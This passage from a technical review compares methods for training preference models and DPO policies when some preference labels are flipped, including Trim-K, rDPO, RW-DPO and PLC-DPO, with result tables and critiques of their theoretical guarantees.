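| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | ≈0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
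| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Both trimming methods have zero divergence on data without flips if the analyst knows there are no flips and sets $K=0$. With $K=48{,}000$ on the same clean data, the divergence is 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

Trim-K works very well when the flipped pairs are exactly the ones it removes. It is hardly better than DPO against random flips, because only about 30% of the pairs it removes are flipped. It is worse than DPO against targeted flips, because it removes 42% of the flipped pairs along with many correctly labeled ones.

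rDPO, which had the true flip rate, is easily the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Its correction multiplies the part of the gradient that depends on the label by $1/(1-2c)$, or 2.5 at $c=0.3$. This exactly offsets the cancellation that random flips cause. If the flips all push in one direction, it multiplies their effect too.

The quadratic penalty provides most of the protection against targeted flips, partly by preventing the model from learning. According to the published distances, the untrained reference's parameters are about 20.2 from those of clean DPO. Trim-K with the penalty ends 21.2 away, so training has not brought it any closer by this measure. WDPO, a method designed for shifts in the data distribution, has almost the same divergence in every column, including the one without flips.

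Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted test on 6,000 pairs from each of three data sets. In this table, the two labeled responses are the only candidates, and 30% of the pairs have flipped labels.

| Data set | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

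Trimming alone worsens results on all three, and combining it with the penalty improves little on the penalty alone. With 5% of preference labels flipped, every method that used the penalty did worse than plain DPO.

They also fixed the share of targeted flips at 20%, varied $K$, and chose the best value by comparing the results with the clean policy. For the two versions without the penalty, the best value was $K=0$ (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs. For the versions with the penalty, it was usually 32%, the largest value tested. The best $K$ is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

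For a neural policy, the change in gradient from flipping a preference label depends on the current parameters, so the impact of each flip has to be recomputed during training, and the theory no longer applies.

### Weights that discard or reverse a label

Besides its combined loss, ROPO learns a weight for each pair. Luo and colleagues describe these weights as nonnegative, with a budget that fixes how much of the data ROPO retains. If weights are capped at 1, the pairs with the smallest losses get weight 1 until the budget runs out, and the rest get 0. Because ROPO's loss falls as the fitted probability of the label rises, this is trimming by likelihood, and it likewise tends to drop genuine upsets. ROPO can discard a label but not reverse it. Its guarantee covers the algorithm's convergence, not the accuracy of the estimates.

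RW-DPO, the reliability-weighted method of Luo and colleagues, can do both. Each pair has a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1, and the likelihood is Copas's, with a separate flip probability of $1-w$ for each pair:

$$wu+(1-w)(1-u).$$

At $w=1$ the pair is used as in DPO, at $w=\tfrac12$ it has no effect, and at $w=0$ the method treats the label as reversed. Without a penalty, the method could reverse every label that is inconsistent with the fitted model.

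RW-DPO therefore penalizes $-\log w$. The penalty starts with slope $\lambda$ and gradually flattens until $-\log w$ reaches $a\lambda$, after which it is constant. The initial slope keeps most weights at exactly 1. Full reversal is still possible because the penalty is only $a\lambda^2/2$ even at $w=0$.

To update a weight, the algorithm replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current value, where the slope is $\varpi=\max\{0,\lambda+(\log w)/a\}$. A pair that the model agrees with gets $w=1$. For a contradicted pair, let $t=1-2u$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

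$$w_{\text{new}}=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\varpi\,(1+t)}{2t\,(1+\varpi)}\Big\},$$

and $w_{\text{new}}=0$ if $\varpi=0$. The algorithm alternates between this update and weighted DPO steps. In the update it divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' spread. Margins grow during training, and without this step the method would flag more and more pairs.

The next table shows the result with the constants from the language-model experiment, assuming that the spread is 1. The R3M column uses $\lambda=0.5$.

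| Signed margin | DPO pull | R3M pull | RW-DPO weight | RW-DPO pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.004 |

With these constants no weight falls below 0.54, so the method never reverses a label. A pair's influence still fades quickly, because a weight near one half leaves almost no information in the pair. RW-DPO as run on language models therefore behaves like a redescending loss. It downweights upsets and leaves expected results at full weight, so it should widen margins on clean data.

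### What the consistency theorem assumes

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO recovers the direction of the coefficients and flags all but a vanishing share of the flips even when a fixed share of labels is wrong, a case R3M's theory does not cover. Their proof requires that the reward be linear in bounded features, that each label be either intact or fully reversed, and that the initial fit point in nearly the right direction. If feature-dependent flips have pushed the initial fit in the wrong direction, RW-DPO can stay close to it.

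The theorem also requires the typical margin to grow faster than $\log n$. Genuine upsets then disappear except among a vanishing share of close pairs, which removes the main difficulty in recognizing flips. In real preference data, collecting more pairs does not increase the margins. The bound on the error in direction more than triples with each pass of the algorithm, so the theorem does not show that further passes help.

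None of the tested settings meets the conditions of the main theorem. An extension of the theorem covers some of these settings, but not the language model setting.

### RW-DPO in simulations

The simulations fitted linear rewards to 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with 10 or 50 features, and tuned every method on validation data with correct labels. The first two columns give the error relative to the length of the true coefficient vector. The first is for data without flips, and the second is an average over random flips at rates of 10% to 40%. The other columns are for simulations in which only pairs with margins of at least 3.5 could be flipped.

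| Method | Error, no flips | Error, random flips | Angle error | Flips flagged | Flags that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.632 | 8.6° | – | – |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.406 | 8.4° | – | – |
| Copas's method | 0.311 | 0.385 | 5.3° | – | – |
| Trimmed likelihood | 0.722 | 0.410 | 5.4° | 94% | 95% |
| Penalized shifts, as in R3M | 0.466 | 0.393 | 6.9° | 99% | 19% |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.381 | 5.3° | 95% | 91% |

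RW-DPO has the lowest error under random flips, but its error is only 0.004 lower than that of Copas's method. Its improvement over DPO is almost entirely in the scale of the coefficients. The average angle between the estimated and true coefficients was about 22° for both RW-DPO and DPO, so a ranking would hardly change.

When the flips are in lopsided pairs, plain trimmed likelihood does about as well as RW-DPO, and its flags are slightly more accurate. Penalized shifts flag far too many pairs because the formula for $\delta_i$ gives a positive shift to every label with a pull above $\lambda$, whether it is a flip, a genuine upset or a close call.

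The first column makes RW-DPO look better than it should. With a flip rate of zero, rDPO is the same as DPO and would have had an error of 0.162, so the tuning grid for rDPO evidently left out zero. The grids for the other methods may have had the same gap.

RW-DPO cut the average angle error only from 34° to 32° when the features were skewed and flips depended on a feature irrelevant to the true preference. No method recovered the direction at a flip rate of 40%.

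### RW-DPO in fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A separate reward model compared its responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs. PLC-DPO, also from 2026, estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

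| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO, true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The experiment did not include Hölder-DPO, so its results do not show which of the two methods performs better. It also left out Dr. DPO and ROPO, both of which had lower average win rates than PLC-DPO in an earlier comparison by PLC-DPO's developers.

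RW-DPO with 30% of pairs flipped outperforms DPO with none flipped, but removing flipped pairs cannot be the main reason, because RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the other pairs. PLC-DPO corrected flipped and unflipped pairs in equal proportion and performed just as well as RW-DPO.

A likelier explanation is that both methods let the policy move further from the reference model. Without added flips, RW-DPO already had a win rate of 48.8% after one epoch, while DPO had 37.8% and needed a second epoch to reach 50%. cDPO, which compresses margins, has the lowest win rates, and rDPO, which widens them, does better than DPO. The methods rank differently when judged by how well they predict correct labels. With 30% flips, accuracy on clean test pairs was 66.9% for cDPO, 65.3% for DPO and 61.2% for RW-DPO. Running DPO with a smaller $\beta$ or for more epochs would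 show how much of RW-DPO's advantage comes only from moving further from the reference model.

### Separately trained reward models

Much of this evidence applies to both reward models and DPO. The RW-DPO simulations fit a linear Bradley–Terry reward without a language model, and Trim-K's calculation also holds exactly for a reward that is linear in frozen features. The main difference is that a developer using a reward model can offset inflated rewards by raising $\beta$ in the reinforcement-learning stage, while in DPO the wider margins directly change the policy.

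Fewer studies test these methods directly. In 2024, Bukharin and colleagues described research on robust reward modeling as limited, and nobody seems to have tested trimmed, density power or gamma-divergence losses on neural reward models yet. R3M's robot experiments are the clearest test of a clipped loss.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical result for trimming when an attacker can change both the labels and the features of a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. The method first filters out pairs with outlying features. It then fits a linear reward by trimmed likelihood, using concentration steps and keeping a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the pairs. Finally, it passes the reward to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also tolerates corruption.

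If the data cover all relevant behaviour well, the resulting policy's shortfall from the best one is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker coverage assumptions, the shortfall grows like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The bound allows for a bias that disappears only as the trimmed share goes to zero, so it is consistent with Čížek's objection to likelihood trimming. A limit on the length of the coefficient vector keeps separation from producing infinite rewards. The concentration steps start with all coefficients at zero, where every label has probability one half, so the first selection is arbitrary. The method is guaranteed to reach only an approximate stationary point.

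The most recent large trial keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and learns the weights from trusted data. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, choose weights so that a reward model trained on the weighted pairs does well on a small, carefully checked target set. Suppose training consists of a single gradient step of size $\eta$. If $L'$ is the loss on the target set and $\ell_i$ the loss on pair $i$, then

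$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i}=-\eta\,\nabla L'^{\top}\nabla\ell_i .$$

A pair therefore gains weight if learning from it also reduces the target loss, and loses weight if learning from it increases that loss. The actual method differentiates through long stretches of training, which worked better than differentiating through single steps. Weights cannot go below zero, so the method can ignore a wrong label but not reverse it.

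The training data included up to 155,577 human preferences from Arena, the platform behind Chatbot Arena, and most tests used a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. In the test that most resembled contamination, Driss and colleagues added pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. These pairs raised the test loss under ordinary training, especially when they made up much of the data. Learned weights reversed this increase in almost all cases, and the flagged pairs' weights fell during optimization.

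Weighting produced a larger gain on preferences about science, mathematics and code, where it reduced the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives 0.693. The Arena votes cover many other subjects, so much of this gain probably came from favouring relevant votes rather than from removing wrong labels.

The method needs pairs with trusted labels, about 3,000 to 6,800 of them in the main tests. With a fixed number of science pairs, Driss and colleagues got the best results by reserving 250 for choosing the weights and training on the rest. They also fitted a rule that predicts a pair's weight from text embeddings of the prompt and the two responses. They fitted it on about 50,000 pairs with the small model, and it improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on new pairs.
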